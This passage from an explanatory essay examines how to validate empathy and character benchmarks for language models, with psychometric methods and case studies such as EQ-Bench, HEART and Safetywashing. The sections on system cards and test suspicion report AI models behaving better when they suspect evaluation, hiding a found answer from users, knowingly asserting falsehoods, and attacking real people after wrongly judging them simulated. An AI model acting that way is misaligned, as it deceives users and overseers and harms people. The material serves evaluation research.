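Models may be less consistent than people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave people and models a personality scale and reworded versions of it. The people's answers stayed stable, while the models' shifted with context and prompting. Those models are now old, and the finding concerns questionnaires, so it is weak evidence of how today's models treat upset users. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) points out that many moral benchmarks assume models have stable values. Experiments on people have linked the smell of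 cinnamon rolls to more helpful behaviour and lawnmower noise to less. A benchmark builder can run a similar test by adding an irrelevant detail, such as the weather, to half the scenarios and checking whether the scores change.

### What developers publish about character

Developers now write down the character they want before they train for it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Such a document partly defines the construct, since it commits the developer to behaviour that outsiders can look for. Evidence that a model behaves that way appears mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany a release.

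Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains an unusually large test of character. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each session, an investigator model plays the user, sets up the situation and probes the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, including warmth, sycophancy, condescension and "character drift", the loss of good traits over a very long conversation. The investigators were Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 was also the judge.

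On average, Mythos 5.1 came out less warm than Mythos 5 and less sycophantic than earlier models, and with thousands of sessions these averages should be precise. But the charts show only each model's average and a 95% confidence interval, and a narrow interval does not mean that the model behaved consistently. If the sessions are independent, the standard deviation across them is roughly the half-width of the interval times the square root of the number of sessions, divided by 1.96. With 4,000 sessions, for example, a half-width of 0.05 points would imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A reader can't tell how much of that variation is noise and how much comes from the model being warm with some users and cold with others.

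Both investigators ran each conversation scenario, so Anthropic could easily chart the average score for each type of scenario and the agreement between the two runs. This would do much to show whether a trait holds across situations and repeated runs. It would also help readers interpret the warmth result. The judge scores every transcript on every dimension, including transcripts of attempted fraud and requests for weapons, so a model could lose warmth points by being colder to people who deserve it. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores partly reflect the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. But those comparisons are less useful if models react differently to the mix.

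A model's honesty can depend heavily on the situation. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The 904 MASK prompts included instructions to assert that the moon landing was a hoax, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false but thought going along with it was harmless. In a third test, the answer to a coding task was in the files, and when Mythos 5.1 found it, it used the answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Hartshorne and May found similar variation across situations in children's honesty. An average over the three tests would not help someone who cares about only one of them.

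Anthropic also lists limitations of the audit. Most sessions are in English, simulated users may not behave like real ones, and very long conversations get limited coverage. The last limitation affects tests for character drift, which by definition appears only in very long conversations. The report on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, has similarly mixed results. Anthropic found the model markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise.

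### Suspicion of being tested

This averaging does not help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The model may then show its best behaviour instead of its typical behaviour, so the benchmark would measure ability rather than propensity. High reliability does not rule this out, because if the model detects a test in every scenario, all its scores will shift in the same direction and the results will still be consistent.

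Suppose a model responds considerately 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of the benchmark's scenarios, it will score about 89%. If it suspects 5% of ordinary conversations, users will get considerate replies about 62% of the time. In general,

$$\text{gap} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})(p_{\text{suspecting}} - p_{\text{unsuspecting}})$$

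where each $q$ is the share of conversations in which the model suspects a test and each $p$ is its rate of good behaviour. Either factor can be zero. A model that always suspects a test and never acts on it would have a perfectly valid score.

The first factor is now large in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and alignment evaluations often involve stranger situations than a request to shorten an email. Still, a benchmark builder can no longer assume that a leading model will believe a scripted crisis is real.

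A model may also recognise a test without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tracks open statements of suspicion, warns that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware. In one simulated case in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model responded well, refusing to make major decisions for the user and pointing them back to a therapist and to the people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet a tool that translates internal activity into words described one passage as a "scoring-maximizing model-written response to an emotional support prompt". The tool may be wrong, and the model might have behaved just as well with a real user, but the transcript alone can't settle either question, even if more judges read it.

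Published figures on the second factor, the effect of suspicion on behaviour, are harder to find. In Anthropic's audit of the final Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that internal readings tied the suspicion to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is sound, particularly because Claude's constitution says the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic did report that the effects had so far been modest for Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

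A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Among the patterns in Mythos 5.1's internal activity, Anthropic lists cases in which the model thought it was in a fake environment that tested whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to excuse such behaviour as play-acting. During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If a model thinks a user is fictional, a cruel reply should therefore still count against it, while a kind reply is weaker evidence than it looks.

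### Comparing the test with ordinary use

The direct check is whether a model behaves the same way in the benchmark as it does with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough version of this check at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They first had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and label each one as a test or as real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The model could therefore recognise the tests when asked, but it may not have been thinking about whether it was being tested while it worked.

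Their alternative starts with real conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, these replies came within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies also correlated with the rates after release, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, forecasts based on these replies did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and they underestimated one behaviour 21-fold.

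The method used to test for misbehaviour can also test for warmth. The tester collects ordinary conversations in which users mention bad news, cuts them at that point, and has every model reply. Raters score these replies together with the benchmark replies, by the same rules and without knowing which is which. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication, though it is a rougher guide. Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat chats correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

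If scores fall in the replayed conversations, the cause may be the different requests rather than suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as an unconvincing simulated user. It takes tasks from real use and runs them inside the test environment. An odd task would look suspicious in real life too, so it distorts a score less than a clumsy imitation of real life does. An empathy tester can use the same design by adding a third set of replies, to ordinary requests presented in the benchmark's format. If these replies differ from the ones in real conversations, the format is probably responsible, and the builder can fix it. The scenarios are probably responsible if the replies differ from those given to the benchmark's own scenarios.

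The tester should compare the models' ranking as well as their average scores. If every model scores one point lower outside the benchmark, the ranking still holds and the benchmark scores are simply too high. But models differ in how readily they treat a conversation as a possible test. Suppose one model scores 9 in the benchmark and 7 in ordinary conversations, while another scores 8.5 and 8. The first ranks higher in the benchmark only because being tested raises its score more.

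## Testing the overlap with general capability

An empathy score can be stable across scenarios, repeated runs and real conversations and still measure only general capability, which is stable too. To check for this, a tester has to collect empathy and capability scores for many models and see how closely they correlate. Psychologists did this with people, using tests of emotional intelligence and of ordinary intelligence, and then had to decide how high a correlation was too high.

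### Emotional intelligence and intelligence in people

Early ability tests of emotional intelligence seemed to meet Mayer's condition that a new intelligence should correlate moderately with known ones. *TIE*, a 2014 paper introducing another such test, cites correlations of 0.31 to 0.39 with verbal intelligence. Even so, Joseph and Newman (2010) listed possible redundancy with cognitive ability among the problems that had held the field back.

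Of the four branches of emotional intelligence in the model behind the MSCEIT, understanding emotions overlaps most with general intelligence. In pooled results from 15,333 people, this branch correlated with intelligence at 0.43, while perceiving emotions, managing them, and using them to aid thought each correlated at only about 0.20. Intelligence therefore shares about 18% of its variation with understanding emotions and about 4% with each of the other branches. The vocabulary-like questions about understanding emotions can't fully explain that branch's stronger correlation, because in the pooled data each branch correlated as strongly with fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) as with crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge, including vocabulary).

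To find where emotional intelligence belongs in the hierarchy of abilities, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, gave 688 students the MSCEIT and a range of cognitive tests, then compared several structures. Emotional intelligence fitted best as one broad ability beneath the general factor, similar in standing to fluid intelligence or visual processing. Evans and colleagues replicated the result in 2019 with other tests of emotional ability.

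If two emotion tests each correlate 0.5 with the general factor and have nothing else in common, they should correlate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other. If they correlate 0.45 instead, the general factor can't explain the extra 0.20, but another ability that both tests require might.

By the same arithmetic, two empathy benchmarks that each correlate 0.80 with capability should correlate 0.64 with each other for that reason alone. A correlation of 0.64 would therefore be no evidence that empathy is a separate attribute, though a builder might report it as good convergent validity.

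Mayer and colleagues now expect emotional intelligence to correlate about 0.60 with other broad intelligences. This is higher than the pooled figures partly because it covers the whole ability rather than a single branch and is adjusted for noise. A correlation of 0.60 would still leave 64% of the variation unshared.

By contrast, Wan Husin's *Emotional intelligence: new ability or renowned traits?* (2017) tested 710 Malaysian undergraduates and found emotional intelligence too weakly connected with cognitive intelligence to count as an intelligence, which also fails Mayer's own condition.

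A construct can overlap with a general factor without being redundant. Vocabulary and spatial ability both overlap with general intelligence, but a vocabulary test alone would be a poor way to choose an architect. A construct is redundant only if almost no reliable variance remains after removing the overlap. Wendt's team came close to finding this for mindreading tests, which correlated 0.85 with general cognitive ability.

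A benchmark builder also can't apply the human figures to models. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence?* analysed the GECo tests and found that people's skill at regulating their own emotions was independent of general ability. But a model's score on the same questions reflects its knowledge of psychologists' advice, so the score should rise with general capability.

### Correcting for unreliability

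An observed correlation usually understates the overlap between the attributes themselves, because noise puts a ceiling on it. The standard correction divides the correlation by that ceiling:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Suppose an empathy score correlates 0.60 with a capability score, and their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.90. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.60/√(0.70 × 0.90), or 0.76, and the shared variation from 36% to 57%.

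From the same numbers, 30% of the variation in the empathy score is noise, because the reliability is 0.70. Capability accounts for 57% of the other 70%, or 40% of the total. The remaining 30% is reliable and unrelated to capability, so only that part could reflect something new.

The reliability in the formula should measure how stable the ranking would be with new scenarios. If the builder instead uses the reliability from rerunning the same scenarios, say 0.95, the corrected correlation is only 0.65.

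The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.80. Dividing both ends by √0.63 gives 0.34 to slightly more than 1, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the interval covers everything from a small overlap to complete redundancy.

### EQ-Bench and the 0.97

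The most striking overlap in this field is the 0.97 correlation between EQ-Bench and the academic exam MMLU. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) presented it as convincing evidence in the benchmark's favour.

He had a coherent reason to expect language models' emotional understanding to rise and fall with their other abilities. Studies of people disagree about whether emotional intelligence and IQ are related at all, but people differ in their genes and upbringing, while models mostly share one type of architecture and learn from similarly huge collections of text. He also wanted a benchmark that tracked how intelligent a model seems in use. EQ-Bench correlated 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. If 60 questions about fictional quarrels can replace the 14,079 questions of MMLU, testers save a lot of time and money.

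A correlation of 0.97 with MMLU is excellent for an inexpensive proxy for general capability, but poor for a test called EQ-Bench. Squaring 0.97 gives 94%, which leaves 6% of the variation for noise and anything specific to emotions. The questions may well require emotional understanding, but across those models the scores added almost no information about it beyond what MMLU already provided. It would have been more accurate to name EQ-Bench as a short test of general capability that uses emotional dialogues.

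EQ-Bench also agreed poorly with SECEU, the test it most resembled. The two ask nearly the same kind of question, yet their correlation was below 0.3 across the nine models with both scores. A measure of emotional understanding should agree more closely with another such measure than with an academic exam. Paech blames SECEU, plausibly, because it placed Curie, a weak early OpenAI model, at or above the human average. But if SECEU is a bad test, the low correlation is not evidence for or against EQ-Bench, which then has no evidence of convergent validity.

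The 0.97 correlation depends on a very mixed group of models. Sixteen models in Paech's tables have both scores, and their MMLU results run from 27, barely above guessing on a four-option test, to 86. Among the nine that scored above 60 on MMLU, the correlation is about 0.83. Without GPT-4, the strongest of them, it is about 0.63. These samples are tiny, but they show that the 0.97 describes the gap between weak and strong models better than the differences among good ones. Llama 2 70B and the much smaller OpenChat 3.5 were almost level on MMLU (63 and 64), while EQ-Bench put Llama more than 14 points ahead. That gap might reflect emotional understanding or benefits of size that MMLU misses, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell which.

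### HEART and the claim of a separate ability

*HEART* presents supportive dialogue as a capability distinct from general reasoning and fluency. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.70, across 15 models, between HEART ratings and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

The argument that HEART measures something separate from general capability depends on exceptions to the correlation. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview both scored 65 on the index, but o3 led by more than 115 Elo points on HEART, equivalent to winning about 66% of comparisons on the conventional scale. GPT-4.1 mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on HEART despite trailing by 18 points on the index. These differences could matter to someone choosing a model. But any correlation below 1 produces exceptions, and pairs picked because their mismatches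 are large can't show whether those mismatches would recur with new dialogues.

The correlation also depends heavily on which companies' models are in the sample. Without Meta's three Llama models, which did badly on both measures, it falls to about 0.41. Without Google's three Gemini models, it rises to about 0.90. Most of the apparent separation therefore comes from Google's models scoring lower on HEART than their general capability would predict. They may have been worse at emotional support, or they may have had a house style that the judges disliked.

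Hippocratic AI, which led the work, also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI for healthcare, and its own Polaris 4.0 came second on HEART with 1604 points, close behind GPT-5. Polaris is not among the 15 models in the correlation. The paper concludes that empathy needs specialised tuning and should not be left to general intelligence, and specialised tuning is the company's business. This interest doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

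HEART's 300 dialogues would allow a better test. A tester could split them into two halves and, in each half, fit a line that predicts a model's HEART rating from its capability score. The difference between a model's actual and predicted rating is its *residual*. If the residuals from the two halves are unrelated, they are noise. If models that beat their prediction in one half also beat it in the other, the residuals reflect real differences between models, though these could be in emotional support or in some other quality that both halves rewarded.

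For now, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a broad ability beneath a general factor, like the one MacCann's team found in people. It only weakly supports any stronger claim, because with 15 models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.89.

### The Safetywashing method

Builders of safety benchmarks face the same problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and introduces a general test for it. Anyone with a set of benchmark results can apply the test to empathy.

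They began with a *benchmark matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Theirs covered 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

They then found the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If $B$ is the rescaled matrix and $v_1$ is the list of weights, a model's capability score is

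$$c_i = (B v_1)_i = \sum_j B_{ij} v_{1j}$$

If there are only two benchmarks and they are positively correlated, both weights are 1/√2. A model that is 1.2 standard deviations above average on one and 0.8 above average on the other gets a capability score of (1.2 + 0.8)/√2 = 1.41. In the actual data, the scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. That figure follows almost directly from how closely the benchmarks agreed. If $b$ benchmarks all correlate $\bar r$ with one another, the first component's share is

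$$\frac{1 + (b-1)\bar r}{b}$$

The average correlation was 0.675, which with 12 benchmarks gives the first component a 0.70 share of the variance. A dominant first component therefore means that the benchmarks mostly rank models alike. It doesn't show that the models have a single internal mechanism called intelligence.

The last step is to compare the capability scores with the scores on the benchmark in question. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. When there are no ties, it is

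$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on empathy. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. Using ranks keeps one terrible model from dominating the result merely by being far away from the others.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. As examples of high correlations, they cited the average of 0.675 between capability benchmarks and the 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests. But 0.675 is too low a yardstick for correlations with a composite of 12 benchmarks, because the composite contains less noise than any single benchmark. A thirteenth benchmark that correlated 0.675 with each of the 12 would correlate about 0.81 with their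 composite. An empathy benchmark that correlates about 0.81 with the composite is therefore as closely related to it as a typical capability benchmark would be.

### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

By that standard, ETHICS was an ordinary capability benchmark. It tests whether a model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations, and it correlated 0.822 with the capability score. Ren's team scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, and two others in the same part of the study correlated negatively with capability. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer, correlated −0.668, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harm in text adventure games, correlated −0.499.

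The researchers suggest an explanation that fits the distinction between ability and propensity. ETHICS tests what a model knows about right and wrong, while the other two measure what a model tends to do. Knowledge should grow as models become more capable, but their conduct won't necessarily improve. By the same reasoning, scores on the ability test based on the tenant's email will probably rise with capability, while scores on the propensity test may not.

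Ren and colleagues then warn against relying on this distinction without testing it, having found intuition to be a poor guide throughout. For example, scores on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, correlated −0.373 with capability when the text didn't contain the answer and 0.768 when it did, even though both halves have the same name and subject. A propensity benchmark can also correlate with capability if, for example, only strong models understand the situation well enough to show the propensity.

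They also call the correlations for both propensity benchmarks low, even though the −0.668 for sycophancy is about as far from zero as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. The sign makes no difference for discriminant validity, as their own tests of dangerous knowledge show. A model earned a better safety score by getting more questions about biological weapons wrong, so the benchmark was a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, and its results correlated −0.875 with capability. The sycophancy result is more interesting because greater capability doesn't logically require flattery, but a reader could still have guessed much of the sycophancy ranking from the capability ranking.

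The MACHIAVELLI result is also imprecise: with 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.75. All of these figures describe models available in 2024. Developers have since trained against sycophancy, and Anthropic has reported that its newer, more capable Claude models flatter less than their predecessors. How a propensity relates to capability depends on what developers choose to train, so a benchmark builder has to measure the relation again for each generation of models.

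The scoring rule can change the overlap even when the answers stay the same. Ren's team showed this with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.201. The two differ because the Brier score adds a calibration term to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, so ranking models by Brier score mostly ranks them by accuracy.

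An empathy score can be the same kind of sum. If the judge gives points for noticing distress and for giving correct advice about a lease, legal knowledge will raise the total. The builder should publish the two scores separately and calculate how much each overlaps with general capability.

### Why almost every benchmark agrees with every other

Benchmarks tend to correlate with one another, so a high correlation with MMLU is less damning than it would otherwise be. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in their results. An earlier study of 29 models, by Burnell and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.56.

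Scores on different benchmarks correlate this strongly partly because models differ so much in scale. One model may have a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) as another, and may have learned from far more text. More parameters and more text both improve performance on nearly everything. Human intelligence has many causes too, but no single one separates people as widely as scale separates models. A table that mixes tiny and huge models will show a correlation between almost any two skills that improve with scale, even if the skills have little else in common.

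Incompetence can have a similar effect. A model that can't follow the required answer format fails tests of mathematics, law and empathy alike. Babbage, an early OpenAI model, couldn't produce enough readable answers to get a score on EQ-Bench. Including many such models makes scores on different benchmarks agree because the same basic failure lowers all of them.

Kearns also explains why it is risky to treat a set of models like a population of people. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The set of available models also changes quickly, so a factor found one year may be gone the next. Both problems affect empathy benchmarks as much as any others.

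### Removing the effect of scale

Kearns tested how much of the agreement comes from model size, using data from 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. This collection of difficult reasoning and language problems includes detecting sarcasm and picking a humorous misspelling of a name. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size:

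$$\hat B_{ij} = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1 + \exp[-\alpha_i(\log n_j - \beta_i)]}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of parameters in model $j$, and $c_i$ is the score from guessing on task $i$, such as 0.20 with five options. The task's difficulty, $\beta_i$, moves the curve left or right, and $\alpha_i$ sets how steeply scores rise with size. If the curve predicts 0.60 for a model that scores 0.68, the model's residual is 0.08. Kearns then correlated the residuals instead of the scores, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

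Size therefore explains a good part of the agreement, but far from all. Models that do unusually well for their size on one task still tend to do so on others, probably because of better data or training. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale because it omits how much text a model was trained on. Parameter count explained 52% of the variation on the misspelled names but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

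Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant general factor is largely a stand-in for scale, but the thesis gives weaker support for this claim. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the factor. The factor had accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and a model that included size split it into three factors that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But another model left size out and only transformed the scores to straighten the curve above, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore seems to come mostly from the transformation, not from including size. Anyone who reports a general factor in benchmark scores should check whether it survives such a transformation.

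An empathy tester can make a simpler adjustment with a *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two scores after removing what each shares with a third variable. For empathy $e$, capability $c$ and the logarithm of size $s$, it is

$$r_{ec \cdot s} = \frac{r_{ec} - r_{es}\,r_{cs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{es}^2)(1-r_{cs}^2)}}$$

Suppose empathy and capability correlate 0.80, empathy and size 0.70, and capability and size 0.80. The partial correlation between empathy and capability, controlling for size, is (0.80 − 0.56)/√(0.51 × 0.36), or 0.56. Among models of similar size, the more capable ones still tend to score higher on empathy, but the relationship is weaker than it is across all models.

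The adjusted figure shouldn't replace the original. A larger model's extra capability is real, and adjusting for size removes some of it. If a benchmark correlates 0.97 with capability before the adjustment and 0.60 after it, a user choosing among models of all sizes still learns very little from the benchmark beyond what capability scores show. The adjusted figure helps show whether empathy and capability go together for any reason besides scale.

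Most leading companies don't publish parameter counts, so the adjustment is often impossible for the models people care about most. Ren's team estimated training compute for 21 of its 26 models as 6 times the parameter count times the amount of training text. *HEART* used the delay before a model's first word as a rough substitute for capacity and found a rank correlation of 0.53 with its ratings. Delay also depends on hardware and on how long a model reasons before answering, so it is a poor basis for a correction.

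### Choosing the models

The choice of models can change the result more than any of these adjustments. Suppose empathy rises with capability in the same way at every level, with the same scatter around the line. A sample with a wide range of capability will then have a higher correlation than a sample with a narrow range:

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{k\,r_{\text{wide}}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{\text{wide}}^2 + k^2 r_{\text{wide}}^2}}$$

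Here $k$ is the standard deviation of capability in the narrow sample divided by that in the wide one. If the correlation is 0.90 across all models and the leading models vary only a quarter as much in capability, the correlation among the leading models will be about 0.46. Two benchmark builders could therefore disagree about whether empathy is redundant or distinct because they tested different samples, even though the relation between empathy and capability is the same.

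The slope of the line and the typical distance of models from it are safer to compare, because neither depends directly on the range. In Paech's data, one extra point on MMLU goes with 0.93 extra points on EQ-Bench across all 16 models and 0.81 among the nine stronger ones. Models typically fall about 3.5 points from the line in the full set and 4.7 among the stronger models. So although the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.83, the relation between the two scores changed little.

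The main sample should come from the population named in the benchmark's claim. If the score is meant to help a housing advice service choose among chat models on sale in 2026, the builder should calculate the correlation on those models. Adding a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters would only raise the correlation. The builder can then repeat the analysis on a wider range of model sizes to see whether empathy improves with scale.

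The builder should remove near-duplicate models from both samples. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, mostly because public leaderboards are full of slightly altered copies. The same model at two reasoning settings should also count once. The builder should limit how many models come from any one company and recalculate the correlation leaving out one company at a time, since HEART's result ranged from 0.41 to 0.90 depending on which company was left out.

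The capability benchmarks have to suit the sample of models too. Leading models now score near the top of many older exams, including MMLU, and an exam on which all the models score about the same tends to correlate weakly with any other test. A builder who used one might mistake the low overlap for discriminant validity. Harder benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning avoid this problem, as long as none of them contains questions about emotions. The reliabilities in the correction should also come from the same models, because a benchmark that easily separates weak models from strong ones may barely separate the strong ones from each other.

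Testing more models narrows the confidence interval, but slowly. With an observed correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.89 for 15 models and from 0.54 to 0.81 for 60. Few benchmark builders can find 60 genuinely different models that a customer might choose today. Builders should publish the interval and compare its upper end with the threshold they set in advance. If the threshold is 0.90 and the corrected interval reaches 0.95, they haven't yet shown that the empathy score measures anything beyond capability.

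## Testing the overlap with other traits and with the method of measurement

A score can be unrelated to general capability and still duplicate another measure. An empathy benchmark may rank models by how agreeable they are, or by how well their style suits one model judge. Emotional intelligence questionnaires seemed to measure something new because they correlated little with intelligence, but researchers then found that they overlapped with personality tests.

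### Emotional intelligence and the Big Five

Davies, Stankov and Roberts made that comparison in 1998, in three studies with 530 people. They looked for factors, or groups of scores that rise and fall together, among measures of emotional intelligence, cognitive ability and personality. The emotional intelligence questionnaires grouped with established personality traits instead of forming their own factor. The only sign of anything separate was a narrow factor for perceiving other people's emotions.

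Van Rooy and colleagues also found, in a 2005 meta-analysis, that the questionnaires overlapped more with the Big Five, and less with intelligence, than ability tests did. In 2017 Dimitri van der Linden and colleagues pooled 142 datasets from 36,268 people to compare emotional intelligence with the general factor of personality, a single dimension on which sociable, calm, agreeable, conscientious and open-minded people score high. Questionnaire scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with this factor, and ability test scores about 0.28. The 2015 paper on why the broad questionnaires predict job performance found that seven familiar attributes, including conscientiousness, extraversion and belief in one's own abilities, together accounted for about 62% of the variation in questionnaire scores.

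Petrides and Furnham had expected the overlap, since they regard trait emotional intelligence as part of personality. In 2001 they analysed Bar-On's questionnaire together with standard personality inventories and found a distinct emotional intelligence factor alongside the broad traits. They think the Big Five spread the emotional parts of personality across several dimensions, and that a single trait combining them is useful.

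A distinct factor is fairly weak evidence for this view. The subscales of one questionnaire share a format, answer options and an author's wording, and they may form a factor for those reasons alone. The critics' 0.85 has a similar problem, because the same people filled in both questionnaires, and someone who likes to make a good impression will do so on both. Since both results could be method effects, neither side can settle the matter with more self-report questionnaires.

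### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate traits from methods. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other. The table below applies this to empathy and warmth, using invented numbers for an imaginary sample of 40 models. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

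| | Empathy, model judge | Warmth, model judge | Empathy, human raters | Warmth, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, model judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Warmth, model judge | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Empathy, human raters | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.70) | |
| Warmth, human raters | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske required two measures of the same trait to agree clearly better than chance. The judge's and the human raters' empathy scores correlate at 0.35, which barely passes, because with 40 models any correlation above 0.31 is statistically distinguishable from zero. This correlation should also exceed the one between different traits measured by different methods, and it is slightly higher than that correlation of 0.30. But it should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method too, and it fails this test badly, because the judge's empathy and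 warmth scores correlate at 0.75. Knowing who did the scoring therefore helps more in predicting the judge's empathy score than knowing which trait was scored.

Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation of 0.35 to 0.44 and the correlation of 0.75 to 0.83, so noise doesn't explain the gap between them. A real tendency for empathetic models to be warm doesn't explain it either, because then the judge's empathy score would also correlate strongly with the human raters' warmth score. That correlation is only 0.30.

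We can roughly estimate the size of each influence if we assume that the influences add up and that each trait counts equally under both methods. Different traits scored by different methods correlate 0.30, so about 30% of the variation in the judge's empathy score is a general good impression that human raters share. The same trait scored by different methods correlates 0.35, so another 5% is specific to empathy. Different traits scored by the same judge correlate 0.75, which is 0.45 above the first figure, so 45% comes from the judge. Of the remaining 20%, half is noise and half is specific to how this judge scores empathy. The judge's 45% might include a real quality that human raters miss, but it affects empathy and warmth alike, so the builder can't call it empathy.

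Averages across many traits can hide this kind of failure. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's three comparisons to language models that play users with assigned personalities. Measures of the same trait correlated 0.73 on average, which looks good. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination passed the two comparisons with other traits in only 33% and 18% of its tests. A builder who publishes several character scores should therefore report the test results for each one.

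Uniformly low correlations are also a problem. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two programs that infer psychological profiles from text, and their scores for the same trait correlated only 0.06 on average. Different traits correlated just as weakly, which the paper treats as a strength because it means that neither program confuses one trait with another. But random scores would show the same pattern, so discriminant validity means little until the measures have shown some convergent validity.

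### Modern versions and their need for models

Psychologists now often replace the inspection of the table with a confirmatory factor model, which treats each score as a sum of trait, method and noise:

$$x_{tm} = \lambda_{tm} T_t + \gamma_{tm} M_m + \varepsilon_{tm}$$

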